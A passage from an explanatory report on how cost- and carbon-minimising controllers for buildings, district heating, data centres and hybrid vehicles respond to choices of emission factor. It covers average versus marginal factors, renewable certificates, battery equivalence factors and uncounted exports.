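When $c_i$ is positive, each extra unit of output from generator $i$ costs more than the last. The cheapest schedule then runs several generators at partial output, set so that one more unit would cost the same from any of them. A learned controller may also stop short of a limit, because its training is imperfect or because it also has to maintain comfort, but a linear carbon term keeps pushing it toward that limit until it gets there.

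### Why the choice changes from hour to hour

Both the grid factor and the COP change during the day. *On Wholesale Electricity Prices and Market Values in a Carbon-Neutral Energy System* (2021) models hybrid systems, in which a fuel boiler backs up a heat pump, and varies the COP with the outdoor temperature and the temperature the heating system needs. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) points out that cold weather makes the pump less efficient just when the building needs the most heat.

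Suppose a hybrid system has a heat pump and a gas boiler that emits 0.20 kg per kilowatt-hour of heat. On a cold evening, the pump has a COP of 2 and grid electricity emits 0.45 kg per kilowatt-hour, so the pump's heat produces 0.225 kg per kilowatt-hour, more than the boiler's. By noon the next day, the COP is 3 and solar power has brought the grid down to 0.30 kg, so the pump's heat produces 0.10 kg, half as much as the boiler's. A controller that minimises total emissions uses only gas in the evening and only electricity at noon. Its daily consumption figures look like a blend, although using one source alone was optimal at each hour.

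Britain's grid is now clean enough that the lower-emission choice between a heat pump and a gas boiler rarely changes. *Britain's Energy Explained* (2026), a monthly summary from the system operator NESO, reports an average carbon intensity of 121 grams per kilowatt-hour for July 2026 and a low of 37. At that average, even a resistance heater emits less than a gas boiler. Because carbon intensity varies, the timing of electricity use still affects emissions. In *Control of heat pumps with CO2 emission intensity forecasts*, Leerbeck, Bacher and colleagues (2020) simulated a controller that schedules a heat pump around forecasts of the Danish grid's carbon intensity.

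Prices create similar patterns. In the lowest-cost schedule in *Funplex* (2024), a study of optimisation methods for energy systems, an on-site generator and grid imports supply electricity at night. In the morning, solar power replaces first the imports and then the generator. A heat pump runs steadily throughout.

### The same objective on a cleaner grid

The British government's emission factors, which go back to 1990, show that a cleaner grid can reverse the choice between gas and electricity with no change in the objective. In 1990, the factor for delivered electricity was 0.747 kg per kilowatt-hour, and a gas boiler would have emitted less than a heat pump with a COP of 3. The factor fell below 0.60 in 1994, low enough for that heat pump to emit less than the boiler. It fell below 0.40 in 2015, when the same became true of a heat pump with a COP of 2, and below 0.20 in 2023, when it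 became true of a resistance heater. Based on average factors, a controller that minimises total emissions in Britain today should switch heating away from gas in almost every case.

Electrification can also cut emissions substantially at national scale. *Power sector benefits of flexible heat pumps* (2023) estimates that the German government's planned heat pump rollout would avoid around 14 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 18% of the emissions from households' buildings in 2022. The estimate assumes that every new heat pump is installed instead of a new gas boiler. It excludes methane leakage, and including it would increase the estimated savings.

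A controller can need a carbon term even where the grid is clean. *Centralized Model Predictive Control Strategy for Thermal Comfort and Residential Energy Management* (2019) suggests penalising emissions in Ontario, where the grid has mixed sources, and optimising for cost alone in Quebec, where more than 99% of electricity is renewable. This makes sense for the house in the study, which has a heat pump and electric baseboard heaters. In a Quebec building with a gas boiler, a controller that considers only cost would burn gas whenever gas heat was cheaper, raising total emissions by almost the full amount the gas emits.

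An objective can also push a controller towards electricity by omitting the emissions from generating it. *Integrating Hydrogen into Ontario's Energy Hub* (2026) includes a carbon price in its cost objective and adds a separate emissions objective that counts only fuel burned directly, not grid electricity. Minimising that emissions objective alone would replace gas with grid power wherever possible, however dirty the grid.

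### Burning gas for heat and power together

A combined heat and power unit burns fuel to generate electricity and captures the waste heat. Running one on gas switches energy sources, because the site uses more gas and buys less power from the grid. *AutoEnergyDesign* (2026), a system that designs energy plants with a language model, describes such a unit by an electrical efficiency $\eta_{el}$ and a thermal efficiency $\eta_{th}$. Its objective adds the cost of grid power, the cost of gas for the boiler and the unit, and a penalty for unmet demand. Replacing the prices with emission factors would turn it into a total-emissions objective. It would still need a penalty for unmet demand, because otherwise switching everything off would give the lowest total.

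If the unit's heat replaces heat from a boiler, running it lowers the total when

$$f_e > \frac{f_g\,(1 - \eta_{th}/\eta)}{\eta_{el}}$$

A unit that turns 35% of its gas into electricity and 50% into useful heat breaks even at a grid emission factor of 0.23 kg per kilowatt-hour. It would lower emissions on the average American grid and raise them in Britain or California. If its heat replaces that of a heat pump with a COP of 3, the break-even factor rises to 0.35, almost exactly the American average.

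When a building buys heat from such a plant, the plant's emissions must also be divided between heat and electricity. The UK Government's methodology lists three ways to do this. The one it uses assumes that a unit of electricity takes twice as much fuel as a unit of heat, which gives the example plant's heat 0.15 kg per kilowatt-hour. Treating the heat as if it came from a 90% efficient boiler gives 0.20 kg. Treating the electricity as if it came from a separate gas-fired power station leaves about 0.09 kg for the heat.

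The plant burns the same amount of gas in every case. A heat pump with a COP of 3 on average American electricity delivers heat at 0.12 kg, which is between the lowest and highest of these figures. A controller choosing between that heat pump and purchased heat would therefore pick a different source depending on the accounting convention.

### Fuel splits in published studies

Most published figures for the fuel split come from planning studies, in which an optimiser chooses the size of the equipment as well as how to run it. The clearest example is *Decarbonization of Existing Heating Networks through Optimal Producer Retrofit and Low-Temperature Operation* (2024), in which a gas boiler and a heat pump supply a district heating network. As the carbon price rose, the heat pump's share of the heat rose from 34% to 84%, with the boiler supplying the rest.

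Even at the highest carbon price, the boiler had almost three times the heat pump's capacity, presumably to cover the coldest hours. At prices of €0.15 and €0.30 per kilogram, the heat pump emitted more in total than the boiler, but it supplied more than four times as much heat. Part of the shift from the boiler to the heat pump came from building a larger heat pump, 8.6 megawatts instead of 2.5, so a controller with fixed equipment could not have shifted as much.

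A higher carbon price doesn't always lead to a larger heat pump. *Optimal Integration Of Heat-Pump And Solar Thermal Energy In The Pre-heating Loop* (2025) optimises a district heating plant that can use gas, electricity, sunlight and, in some variants, wood. In the variant without wood and with the lower of two carbon taxes, the gas boiler and the heat pump each supplied 30% of the annual heat and solar collectors 27.8%, but the mix varied strongly by season. In December, when there was little sun and electricity was expensive, gas became the only profitable source, and the heat pump ran only when power prices dropped. Raising the tax and replacing natural gas with biogas shrank the heat pump from 4.7 to 2.74 megawatts and nearly doubled the solar area. Because the tax and the fuel changed together, the effect of the tax alone can't be determined from this result.

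*New Co-Simulation Variants for Emissions and Cost Reduction of Sustainable District Heating* (2025) reports how the mix of energy sources changes by month in simulated systems with a combined heat and power (CHP) unit. In one variant, the CHP unit supplied 76% of the heat in January and 89% in April, when demand was little more than half as high, and peak-load boilers supplied the rest. In another, the CHP unit's electricity runs a heat pump, but August demand is too low for the unit to operate, so the heat pump draws all its power from the grid. The plant changes energy source with the season because of its operating rules and does not minimise anything hour by hour.

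All three studies are computer models, and none tests a carbon-minimising controller on a working hybrid system. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* reports a trial in an occupied home, but electricity was the only energy source. The controller cut daily heating energy by 19% on average and the energy used for resistance backup by 38%, partly by having the heat pump supply more of the heat. Shifting heat from the backup to the heat pump in the same hour requires no break-even grid factor, because both run on the same electricity and the more efficient one always emits less.

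## Does a lower total mean that the grid emitted less?

A lower total does not guarantee that the grid emitted less. A meter records how much electricity a building uses, but the carbon that power stations emit as a result has to be estimated with an emission factor. The controller minimises the total calculated from that estimate. If the factor is wrong for the purpose, the controller can lower its total while the grid's emissions rise.

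### Three factors for one kilowatt-hour

Suppose that in some hour a grid gets half its electricity from nuclear stations running at full output and half from gas-fired stations that emit 0.40 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The average factor is total emissions divided by total electricity, or 0.20 kg per kilowatt-hour. But if a building uses one kilowatt-hour less, the nuclear stations keep the same output and a gas-fired station burns less fuel. The grid's emissions fall by 0.40 kg, which is the marginal factor.

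The earlier swap of 30 kWh more gas for 20 kWh less electricity raises the total by 1.4 kg at the average factor but lowers it by 2.6 kg at the marginal factor, although the building and the grid are the same in both calculations. In this example, the marginal result is correct for that hour because a gas-fired station responds to the change in demand.

It may not be correct over twenty years. If demand stays lower, developers may build fewer wind farms, and some of the electricity that the building no longer uses would have been clean. Gagnon and Cole (2022), in *Planning for the evolution of the electric grid*, therefore separate a short-run marginal rate, which treats the power stations and lines as fixed, from a long-run one, which lets them change. Write $E(D, K)$ for the grid's emissions when demand is $D$ and its stock of equipment is $K$. The three factors are then

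$$f_{avg} = \frac{E}{D}, \qquad f_{short} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial D}, \qquad f_{long} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial D} + \frac{\partial E}{\partial K}\,\frac{dK}{dD}$$

The last term is the effect of equipment that companies build or close because demand changed. If new wind farms would have supplied 60% of the saved electricity and gas the other 40%, the long-run factor is 0.16, and the same swap raises emissions by 2.2 kg.

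| Factor | What it estimates | Value in the example (kg/kWh) | Effect of the swap (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | A customer's share of the emissions the grid has already produced | 0.20 | +1.4 |
| Short-run marginal | The effect of a change in demand on the existing grid | 0.40 | −2.6 |
| Long-run marginal | The effect of a lasting change in demand, including what gets built | 0.16 | +2.2 |

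The average factor is the natural one for dividing up responsibility, because the customers' shares add up to the grid's actual emissions. It can't predict the effect of a change in demand, except by luck. The short-run factor can predict that effect for an hour or perhaps a year, but it is a poor basis for shares, because if every customer in the example multiplied its consumption by 0.40, the shares would add up to twice what the grid emitted. The long-run factor suits lasting decisions, such as installing a heat pump, but is of little use for deciding whether to use electricity at two o'clock or six o'clock this afternoon.

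### A cleaner average and a dirtier margin

A fall in a grid's average emissions factor does not necessarily mean that adding demand has become cleaner. In *Why marginal CO2 emissions are not decreasing for US electricity*, Holland, Kotchen and colleagues (2022) estimated that the average US rate fell by 28% from 2010 to 2019, while the short-run marginal rate rose by 7%. They used hourly data for both estimates. For the average, they divided the power stations' measured emissions by demand. For the marginal rate, they used a regression to estimate how emissions changed with demand, comparing hours at the same time of day within the same month.

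The main cause was a change in how coal stations were used. Coal-fired generation fell by 48%, which lowered the average, but the remaining stations ran at full capacity less often and spent more time adjusting their output to demand. In the western grid, each extra kilowatt-hour of demand came with 0.11 kWh of extra coal power in 2010 and 0.22 kWh ten years later. Stations also burn more fuel per unit of electricity when they run below capacity, but this accounts for little of the increase.

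The gap between the average and marginal rates is large enough to reverse a controller's choice. The national average in 2019 was 0.86 pounds (0.39 kg) per kilowatt-hour, and the paper's figures imply a marginal rate of about 0.59 kg. The break-even factor for a heat pump with a COP of 2 is 0.40 kg, which lies between the two. A controller using the average rate would narrowly favour the heat pump, while one using the marginal rate would run the boiler. For every 100 kWh of heat, the heat pump would add 29.5 kg to the grid's emissions, while the boiler would emit 20 kg.

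Holland and colleagues also apply their estimates to the switch from petrol to electric cars. They consider a case in which half of new American cars sold in 2030 are electric, which would put nearly 60 million on the road. Burning less petrol would avoid 171 to 235 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, while charging the cars would add 104 to 114 million tonnes at marginal rates. The switch still lowers emissions in every scenario they consider, but using average rates would overstate the net benefit by 27% to 114%.

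These estimates describe an old grid and average over a whole country or a third of one. The regression also measures how the grid responded to ordinary fluctuations in demand, whereas companies would build new power stations to charge sixty million new cars.

### How far ahead to look

*Short-Run Marginal Emission Rates Omit Important Impacts of Electric-Sector Interventions* (2022) raised that last objection in a letter to the editors of the journal that had published the estimates. It argued that short-run rates leave out part of the effect of a change in demand. The economists answered in *Reply to Gagnon et al* (2022), subtitled "Short-run estimates vs. long-run conjectures". Long-run rates are more relevant to lasting changes in demand, but they depend on a forecast, whereas short-run rates are based on data about the existing grid.

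Gagnon and Cole had already tried to measure how much the omission matters. They added 31 patterns of new demand, starting in 2024, to a computer model that projects which power stations the United States will build and close. Some patterns fell mostly in the daytime and others at night. They used the model to calculate the emissions that each pattern caused over 20 years, then checked how well each factor would have predicted those emissions.

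| Factor | Typical error (kg/MWh) | Typical error when projected over the same 20 years (kg/MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run marginal | 131 | 131 |
| Average | 201 | 174 |
| Short-run marginal | 476 | 376 |

Most of the patterns caused emissions of between 200 and 500 kg per megawatt-hour, so an error of 476 is as large as the emissions being predicted. The short-run rate was too high for all 31 patterns because it assigned the new demand to existing coal and gas stations, when new wind and solar farms met much of it in the model. Projecting the short-run rate forward helped only a little, because it accounted for the grid getting cleaner but not for the new demand causing further construction.

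The average did better than the short-run rate because two errors happened to roughly cancel. It included nuclear and hydroelectric power that would not expand to meet new demand, and it included too little wind and solar. Gagnon and Cole warn against expecting these errors to cancel elsewhere. The average also predicted slightly lower emissions for night-time demand, whereas the model showed that daytime demand was cleaner. A controller that used the average to plan a permanent schedule would therefore move load to the night, when the model showed higher emissions.

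The test's obvious weakness is that the long-run rate and the "true" answer came from the same model. It shows that a long-run rate can summarise a model's projections well, but not that the projections resemble the future, which nobody can check for years. WattTime, a non-profit organisation that sells marginal emissions data, says it has avoided long-run estimates for this reason, though it accepts that long-run effects may be significant. In *Cambium 2022 Scenario Descriptions and Documentation* (Gagnon, Cowiestoll and Schwarz, 2023), the laboratory that publishes the American long-run rates tells users not to make the data the sole basis for a decision. It points out that the underlying models assume the whole electricity system minimises its costs, which real companies do not always do.

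The choice of time horizon affects the answer to large policy questions. *Economy-wide evaluation of CO2 and air quality impacts of electrification* uses a model in which the American power system can change, and finds that electrification lowers carbon dioxide emissions even without a national climate policy. It contrasts this result with earlier studies that found smaller benefits, especially those that applied short-run emission rates to a fixed grid.

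### What happened when data centres followed a carbon signal

The consequences of using the wrong factor are easiest to see in a simulation of the whole grid, where emissions can be added up directly. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison have run such simulations twice for data centres, which can move computing work between sites or delay it. These studies don't involve source switching, because electricity is the only energy source, but they test the same electricity factor that a controller with a boiler would use.

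The later study, *ElectricityEmissions.jl* (Gorka, Rhodes and Roald, 2024), used a standard artificial grid with 158 generators and four data centres of 250 megawatts each. Together, the data centres used about a fifth of the electricity. Every day for a simulated year, they could raise or lower their consumption by up to 20%, as long as they did the same total work. They planned these changes to minimise emissions according to one factor. Gorka and colleagues then reran the simulation with the new demand and counted the power stations' emissions.

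| Factor the data centres followed | Emissions attributed to the data centres | Emissions attributed to other customers | Actual grid emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −3.72% | +1.29% | +0.33% |
| Short-run marginal | −0.90% | −1.00% | −1.00% |

(Each row attributes emissions with the same factor that guided the shift.)

With the average factor, the data centres could report a saving of about 112,000 tonnes while the grid emitted 52,000 tonnes more. Other customers' share rose by about 165,000 tonnes, although they had changed nothing. With the marginal factor, the reported percentage saving was much smaller, but the grid did emit less.

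The Californian grid on 10 June 2021 suggests one reason for this. The average factor was lowest in the late afternoon, but earlier in the day the grid was discarding renewable power it couldn't use. Extra demand in those hours could have used the surplus, but a controller following the average would have waited until late afternoon.

Even the marginal factor overestimated the savings. The expected saving from the data centres was about 329,000 tonnes, but the grid's emissions fell by 159,000. A marginal factor is accurate for small changes, and these were large enough to alter which generators responded. One office building is too small to have that effect, but thousands following the same signal could.

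The earlier study, *A Guide to Reducing Carbon Emissions through Data Center Geographical Load Shifting* (Lindberg, Abdennadher and colleagues, 2021), supports the same conclusion but deserves less weight. It used the same artificial grid and let four data centres move work between sites but not between hours. Following the marginal factor cut the grid's emissions by 1.44%, while following either the regional average or the electricity price cut them by 0.68%. All three cuts were smaller than predicted; the predicted cut for the marginal factor was 2.45%.

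According to Gorka and colleagues, however, the emission factors for coal and gas in that study "appear to have been switched". If so, its data centres were run as if coal were cleaner than gas, and the percentages are unreliable. In both studies, using the marginal factor led to lower emissions than using the average, but using the average lowered emissions in the first study and raised them in the second. This difference may be due to the correction, or to the second study also allowing shifts in time. Both studies use a single invented grid and take the marginal factors directly from the model that ran it, whereas a real controller would have to estimate them.

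Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have trained reinforcement-learning controllers on such estimates. For a water heater that combines a heat pump with a resistance element, controllers rewarded for saving electricity used 12–22% less. Controllers rewarded for lowering emissions, calculated at marginal rates, cut them by 18–37% by heating water when the rate was low, sometimes with the less efficient resistance element. A controller for air conditioning learned to cool a building in advance and cut emissions by about 6–16%. These results show that a controller can learn to follow a marginal signal. The researchers also used marginal rates to calculate the emissions savings, so the results can't show whether those rates were right.

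### Can anyone measure the marginal factor?

Researchers who design carbon-aware computing disagree about which emissions factor to use. *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026), which covers sending AI model requests to different regions, treats marginal factors as the correct basis for any decision that moves demand. *LiteCast* (2025), a forecasting method for the same kind of scheduling, uses average factors, which companies use to report their emissions.

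Wiesner and Kao (2025) make the strongest case against marginal factors in *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity*. They accept that the average hides how a grid operates, but object that nobody can observe the marginal factor. Which power station responds to a small change in demand depends on markets, congested lines and many separate decisions, so data providers infer it with statistical models. Different models can give drastically different answers, and there is no true value to compare them with. Electricity Maps, a data provider, stopped offering marginal data in 2025 after working with it for nearly a decade, citing doubts about whether such signals are accurate and verifiable.

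WattTime concedes that marginal emissions can't be measured directly, but says that models can still be tested by comparing their predictions with what happened and rejecting the models that fail. The regression by Holland and colleagues partly avoids this problem because it uses measured emissions and doesn't need to identify which station responded. But it produces averages over long periods, so finding the marginal factor at a particular moment still requires a model.

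Wiesner and Kao would prefer grid operators to publish how much surplus power is available. Their first reason is that coal stations take hours to change their output, so the grid may have surplus coal power if overnight demand is lower than forecast. Using that surplus would add nothing to emissions, but the published marginal factor would be high because coal is the marginal source. This is a good objection to the shortcut of looking up the marginal station's emission rate. It has less force against the marginal factor as Gorka and colleagues define it, the change in total emissions per unit of extra demand, because that change is zero in this situation.

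Their other reason, which is harder to answer, is that a marginal factor near zero doesn't show how much electricity a controller can use before the surplus runs out and a gas-fired power station starts up. The same problem halved the savings in the data-centre simulation. Giving the controller a figure for the available surplus would help.

Surplus power can also be a poor guide. Lindberg and colleagues sent work to whichever region had the most unused low-carbon capacity, and the grid's emissions rose by 0.14%. The transmission lines could not always carry the spare power to the data centre. This is only an approximate test of Wiesner and Kao's proposal, because the measure included idle nuclear, hydroelectric and storage capacity as well as wasted wind and solar power, and the study appears to confuse coal with gas. But a regional total doesn't show whether the spare power can reach the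 data centre. And when there is no surplus anywhere, which on many grids is most of the time, a controller choosing between gas and electricity still needs an estimate of what the next kilowatt-hour will emit.

### When a contract sets the factor to zero

The factors discussed so far are meant to describe power stations, but companies can also set the factor by contract. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which publishes the most widely used rules for corporate emissions accounting, asks companies to report emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains that the location-based method uses the average factor of the local grid, while the market-based method uses the factor for the electricity that the company has contracted to buy. Under the market-based method, a company can report zero emissions if it buys enough renewable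 energy certificates, each of which represents a quantity of renewable generation.

This is harmless in an annual report that also gives the other figure. As an objective for a controller it is disastrous. With $f_e = 0$, the change in the total is just

$$\Delta T = f_g\,\Delta q_g$$

and electricity has vanished from it. Using 1,000 kWh of electricity to save 1 kWh of gas lowers this total by 0.18 kg. On a grid with a marginal factor of 0.40, it adds about 400 kg to what the power stations emit. The controller has no reason to prefer a heat pump to a resistance heater, or a clean hour to a dirty one. In an all-electric building the carbon term is zero whatever the controller does. Only the electricity bill, if the objective includes it, discourages waste.

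Paying for certificates would make a company's electricity clean, as their defenders could argue, if using another kilowatt-hour caused the company to buy another certificate and that purchase caused another kilowatt-hour of renewable generation. If the certificate comes from a wind farm that was already running, it only changes who may claim the output. Bjørn and colleagues concluded in 2022 that renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of companies' climate targets, and Wiesner and Kao cite their paper among the criticisms of current accounting. Certificates can also bring money to new projects, but defenders and critics dispute how often they do.

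The dispute dominated the Protocol's attempt to revise its 2015 electricity rules. The draft, open for comment from October 2025 to January 2026, would have required large organisations to match their certificates to their consumption hour by hour and to get their clean power from places that could plausibly deliver it to them. For electricity not covered in this way, the draft would have replaced the option of using the grid average with an emission factor based on unclaimed generation or on fossil fuels.

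Hourly matching would have been an improvement for a controller. A company with a solar contract could no longer count its electricity as carbon-free at midnight, so the controller could again lower the reported total by saving power at night and by moving load into the day. During the hours the contract covered, though, electricity would still count as zero-emission, and wasting it would not raise the total.

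The draft drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, 62% of them from companies, industry groups and consultants. OneStop ESG's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* (2026) reports that 70% of the 909 respondents who addressed hourly matching gave it little or no support, and only 12% of companies were in favour. Some critics feared that stricter rules would discourage companies from buying clean power at all. Others thought the draft too weak and wanted claims limited to newer projects, so that certificates would pay for growth in clean power.

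In July 2026 the Protocol's standards board asked for further work on several market-based methods, reflecting these different views of how certificates help. It passed the open questions to a technical working group that was due to meet in September, according to Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul*. As of the latest published decision, the revision is unfinished and the 2015 guidance remains in use.

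Even a finished revision would not supply the factor that a controller needs, because both of the Protocol's methods divide emissions among customers and the draft kept that purpose. GHG Protocol is developing a separate form of reporting for the impact of a company's actions. *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* notes that the Protocol already advises using marginal rates to measure such impacts. A company that follows this advice can end up with higher emissions in its accounts. Gorka and colleagues found that shifting demand with one factor and accounting with another often increased the emissions attributed to the data centres. They conclude that companies have a strong incentive to shift demand using whichever factor they will be judged on.

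### When the factors disagree

A designer does not always have to settle which factor is right. If a controller adds $\Delta q_g$ of gas use and saves $|\Delta q_e|$ of electricity, the switch breaks even at

$$f^* = f_g\,\frac{\Delta q_g}{|\Delta q_e|}$$

The switch lowers emissions if every plausible estimate of the grid's factor is above $f^*$, and raises them if every one is below it. Burning 10 kWh of gas to save 20 kWh of electricity breaks even at 0.09 kg per kWh. On the example grid, with factors of 0.16, 0.20 and 0.40, that switch lowers emissions by 1.4 to 6.2 kg, depending on the factor. Burning 60 kWh of gas to save the same electricity breaks even at 0.54 kg per kWh, so it raises emissions under all three factors. The contractual factor of zero is excluded from this comparison because it doesn't estimate what power stations emit.

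The 30-for-20 swap breaks even at 0.27, in the middle of the range, so the designer has to decide what kind of change to assess. The short-run marginal factor is the best guide for shifting load within a day, if a tested estimate exists, and the long-run one is best for replacing a boiler. A learned controller fits neither case neatly, because it chooses new settings every few minutes but an owner may run the same policy for ten years. If that policy always burns gas on winter evenings, the grid's planners will eventually build for a lower evening peak. In such a case, the building burns more gas, but its effect on total emissions is unknown.

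The Californian office may be one of these cases. At the state's average emission factor, its agent could use up to 1.1 kWh of extra gas per kilowatt-hour of electricity saved before total emissions rose. If the saved electricity would have come from a gas-fired station emitting 0.42 kg per delivered kilowatt-hour, the British figure, the limit would be 2.3 kWh. The agent's actual ratio is unpublished. If it was between the two limits, emissions rose according to the average factor but fell according to the gas-fired one.

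## What does an optimiser do with emissions and harms that are not counted?

An optimiser will increase uncounted emissions and harms whenever that lowers the total it minimises, until it reaches the limits of the equipment. Leaving something out of the total has the same effect as giving it an emission factor of zero, like the factor a company can claim by buying renewable energy certificates.

Omitted quantities don't always get worse. A controller that saves coal power also reduces sulphur pollution, although its objective contains no sulphur. Trouble comes when the omitted quantity is a substitute for something in the total, because the controller then gains by exchanging one for the other. (A theorem on omitted attributes, covered in the next section, gives conditions under which this is bound to happen.)

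An emissions total omits greenhouse gases that fall outside its counting boundary, which defines the emissions to include. Even a complete carbon total would omit other harms, such as air pollution.

### A battery that seems free

A hybrid car has a petrol engine, an electric motor and a battery. An ordinary hybrid can't be plugged in, so the battery's energy ultimately comes from petrol, through a generator or braking. A controller decides from moment to moment how much power to draw from the engine and how much from the battery.

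Suppose the controller minimises only the fuel burned on a trip. The motor needs 10 kWh, and the engine and generator turn 30% of the petrol's energy into electricity. With the engine alone, the trip takes 33.3 kWh of petrol. If the battery supplies 1 kWh, the trip takes 30.0 kWh of petrol, an apparent saving of 10%. But the next trip starts with less charge, and recharging the battery takes another 3.3 kWh of petrol, or slightly more after charging losses. The controller has postponed this fuel use until after the measurement ended. *Least costly energy management for series hybrid electric vehicles* (2015) calls this strategy "Full Electric" mode, in which the controller minimises fuel with no condition on the battery's final charge.

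One remedy is to price battery energy in fuel:

$$m_{eq} = m_f + S\,\frac{E_b}{Q}$$

Here $m_f$ is the mass of fuel burned, $E_b$ is the energy drawn from the battery (negative when it charges), and $Q$ is the energy in a kilogram of fuel. $S$ is the equivalence factor, the amount of fuel energy that one unit of battery energy is worth. In the example, $S$ should be about 3.3, so the trip that used the battery scores 30.0 + 3.3 = 33.3 kWh, the same as the trip that didn't.

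The result depends heavily on $S$. If $S$ is 2, draining the battery still seems to save 1.3 kWh. If $S$ is 5, stored energy is given so much weight that the controller runs the engine to charge the battery unnecessarily. The right value also depends on the road ahead. For instance, $S$ should be lower before a long descent because braking will soon recharge the battery.

Learned controllers can use the same formula. *Empirical Analysis of AI-based Energy Management in Electric Vehicles* (2022) sets the reward to a constant minus equivalent fuel consumption. It then compares how the agent charges and discharges the battery under different equivalence factors.

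The other remedy is to set a condition on the battery's final charge, usually that it must match the charge at the start of the trip. Some designers enforce this with a heavy penalty. For a 16-tonne hybrid vehicle, *Transferred Energy Management Strategies for Hybrid Electric Vehicles Based on Driving Conditions* (2020) gives the final charge a weight of 10,000 in the objective. Yan, Zhu and Wu (2024), in *Constrained Optimal Fuel Consumption of HEV*, made the condition a formal constraint instead and compared two ways of training an agent to respect it. One reached the lowest fuel consumption, 3.95 litres per 100 km, but its results varied more during training than the other's.

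The two remedies can lead to the same answer. *Optimal Energy Management of Series Hybrid Electric Vehicles with Engine Start-Stop System* (2022) proves, for its vehicle model and under certain conditions, that a controller can minimise equivalent fuel consumption only if the battery ends at its starting charge. When stored energy is converted to equivalent fuel at the correct rate, the controller gains nothing by leaving the battery emptier or fuller.

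Plug-in hybrids are different because the designer wants the battery to drain. In *Sequence Aware SAC Control for Engine Fuel Consumption Optimization in Electrified Powertrain* (2025), the battery part of the reward is highest when the charge ends the day between 15% and 18%, regardless of where it started, with heavy penalties below 15% and above 85%. The main reward includes fuel and battery charge but not the emissions from recharging, presumably with grid electricity. If the designer's goal is low emissions, the total should include the emissions from recharging.

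Counting emissions from grid electricity changes the equivalence factor, $S$. Petrol releases about 0.24 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of fuel energy, so each kilowatt-hour of electricity from the example car's engine and generator emits 0.79 kg. At the average US grid factor of 0.352 kg per kilowatt-hour and with 10% charging losses, electricity from the plug emits 0.39 kg. In carbon terms, $S$ is therefore about 1.6 instead of 3.3, and draining the battery halves emissions. The two sources emit the same amount at a grid factor of 0.71, slightly above the highest regional average in EPA's list.

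### Solar power that leaves the house

A house with solar panels sometimes produces more electricity than it uses, and the surplus can flow into the grid. Whether that surplus earns a credit affects what a controller does with a battery.

CityLearn is a free simulator in which controllers manage batteries, hot-water tanks and heat pumps in groups of buildings. Nweye and Nagy (2024), in *Applications in CityLearn Gym Environment for Multi-Objective Control Benchmarking in Grid-Interactive Buildings*, define its emissions objective as

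$$\sum_t \max(e_t, 0)\,G_t$$

where $e_t$ is a building's net electricity use in an hour and $G_t$ is the grid's carbon intensity. When the building exports, $e_t$ is negative, and the formula replaces it with zero. The reward for training agents has the same cut-off, as does the cost objective.

In *Should There be Negative Counterfactual Carbon Emissions?*, a discussion on the forum for a CityLearn competition, the user ludwigbald argued that this was a mistake. Clean power sent to the grid should let other power stations generate less, so the house should get credit for the emissions it avoids. An organiser agreed that the rule was a simplification, but replied that fixing it would require a more detailed model of which generators respond and some way to scale the effect of a single home. The user had first thought that exports at least earned money, but then found that the code also stopped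 the cost from falling below zero, so surplus electricity sent to the grid earned neither money nor emissions credit.

The rule can reward a controller for the dirtier choice. Suppose a house has 1 kWh of surplus solar electricity at noon, when exporting it would displace output from a power station that emits 0.50 kg per kWh. By evening that figure has fallen to 0.30 kg. If the battery loses 10% of what it stores, storing the electricity until evening avoids 0.27 kg of emissions, while exporting it at noon avoids 0.50 kg. CityLearn's formula credits the controller with 0.27 kg for storing and nothing for exporting, so the controller stores the electricity and emissions are 0.23 kg higher than if it had exported it.

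The rule does little harm on a grid with a lot of solar power. If the grid already has more solar power at noon than it can use, an exported kilowatt-hour avoids no emissions, so zero is the right credit. The obvious fix, allowing negative emissions at the grid's average factor, would then give too much credit. The organiser was right that the correct figure depends on which generators respond, which is also the problem with marginal emission factors.

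The cut-off also affects neighbours. If one house exports 1 kWh while the house next door imports 1 kWh in the same hour, the pair takes nothing from the wider grid, but the formula still counts the second house's import. The competition added up emissions and electricity bills across all the buildings, as an organiser explained to the user joseph_amigo. It then divided each sum by its value without batteries and added the two ratios with equal weights. If the cut-off applied to each house before the addition, a controller gained nothing by coordinating one house's surplus with another's demand.

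Nobody appears to have measured how much this changes what trained agents do. Nweye and Nagy's experiment had little room to reduce emissions. They simulated a house in Austin, Texas, over 17 days in June. With solar panels and no control, the house emitted 178.0 kg. A hand-written battery schedule reduced that by less than 0.1 kg, while an agent trained on the emissions reward raised it to 180.0 kg, or 183.3 kg when it also controlled the hot-water tank. They attribute this to small storage and a carbon intensity that barely varied.

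Other designers discourage exports on purpose. *Emission-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Electric Vehicle Charging and Carbon Dioxide Reduction* (2026) trains an agent to run a car-charging site with solar panels, using a reward that favours charging cars with surplus solar power over exporting or wasting it. This suits a site owner who wants to use their own power, but it doesn't always reduce the grid's emissions the most.

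An agent can easily cut a charging site's emissions by charging fewer cars, so the same reward also includes a penalty when average user satisfaction falls below 0.8, on a scale that appears to run from zero to one. The designers gave this penalty the same weight, 50, as the one on unused energy, and say this stops the agent from sacrificing drivers' needs. Equal weights don't guarantee that, because satisfaction and energy are measured in different units. Satisfaction of 0.7 adds a penalty of 5 points, the same as leaving a tenth of a kilowatt-hour unused.

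### Carbon from cleared forests

Accounting rules often give wood and other plant fuels an emission factor of zero, even though burning wood releases more carbon dioxide per unit of energy than burning gas. New trees can absorb that carbon dioxide again. National inventories are also supposed to record any loss of forest where the wood is harvested, so counting the emissions from burning as well would count the same carbon twice.

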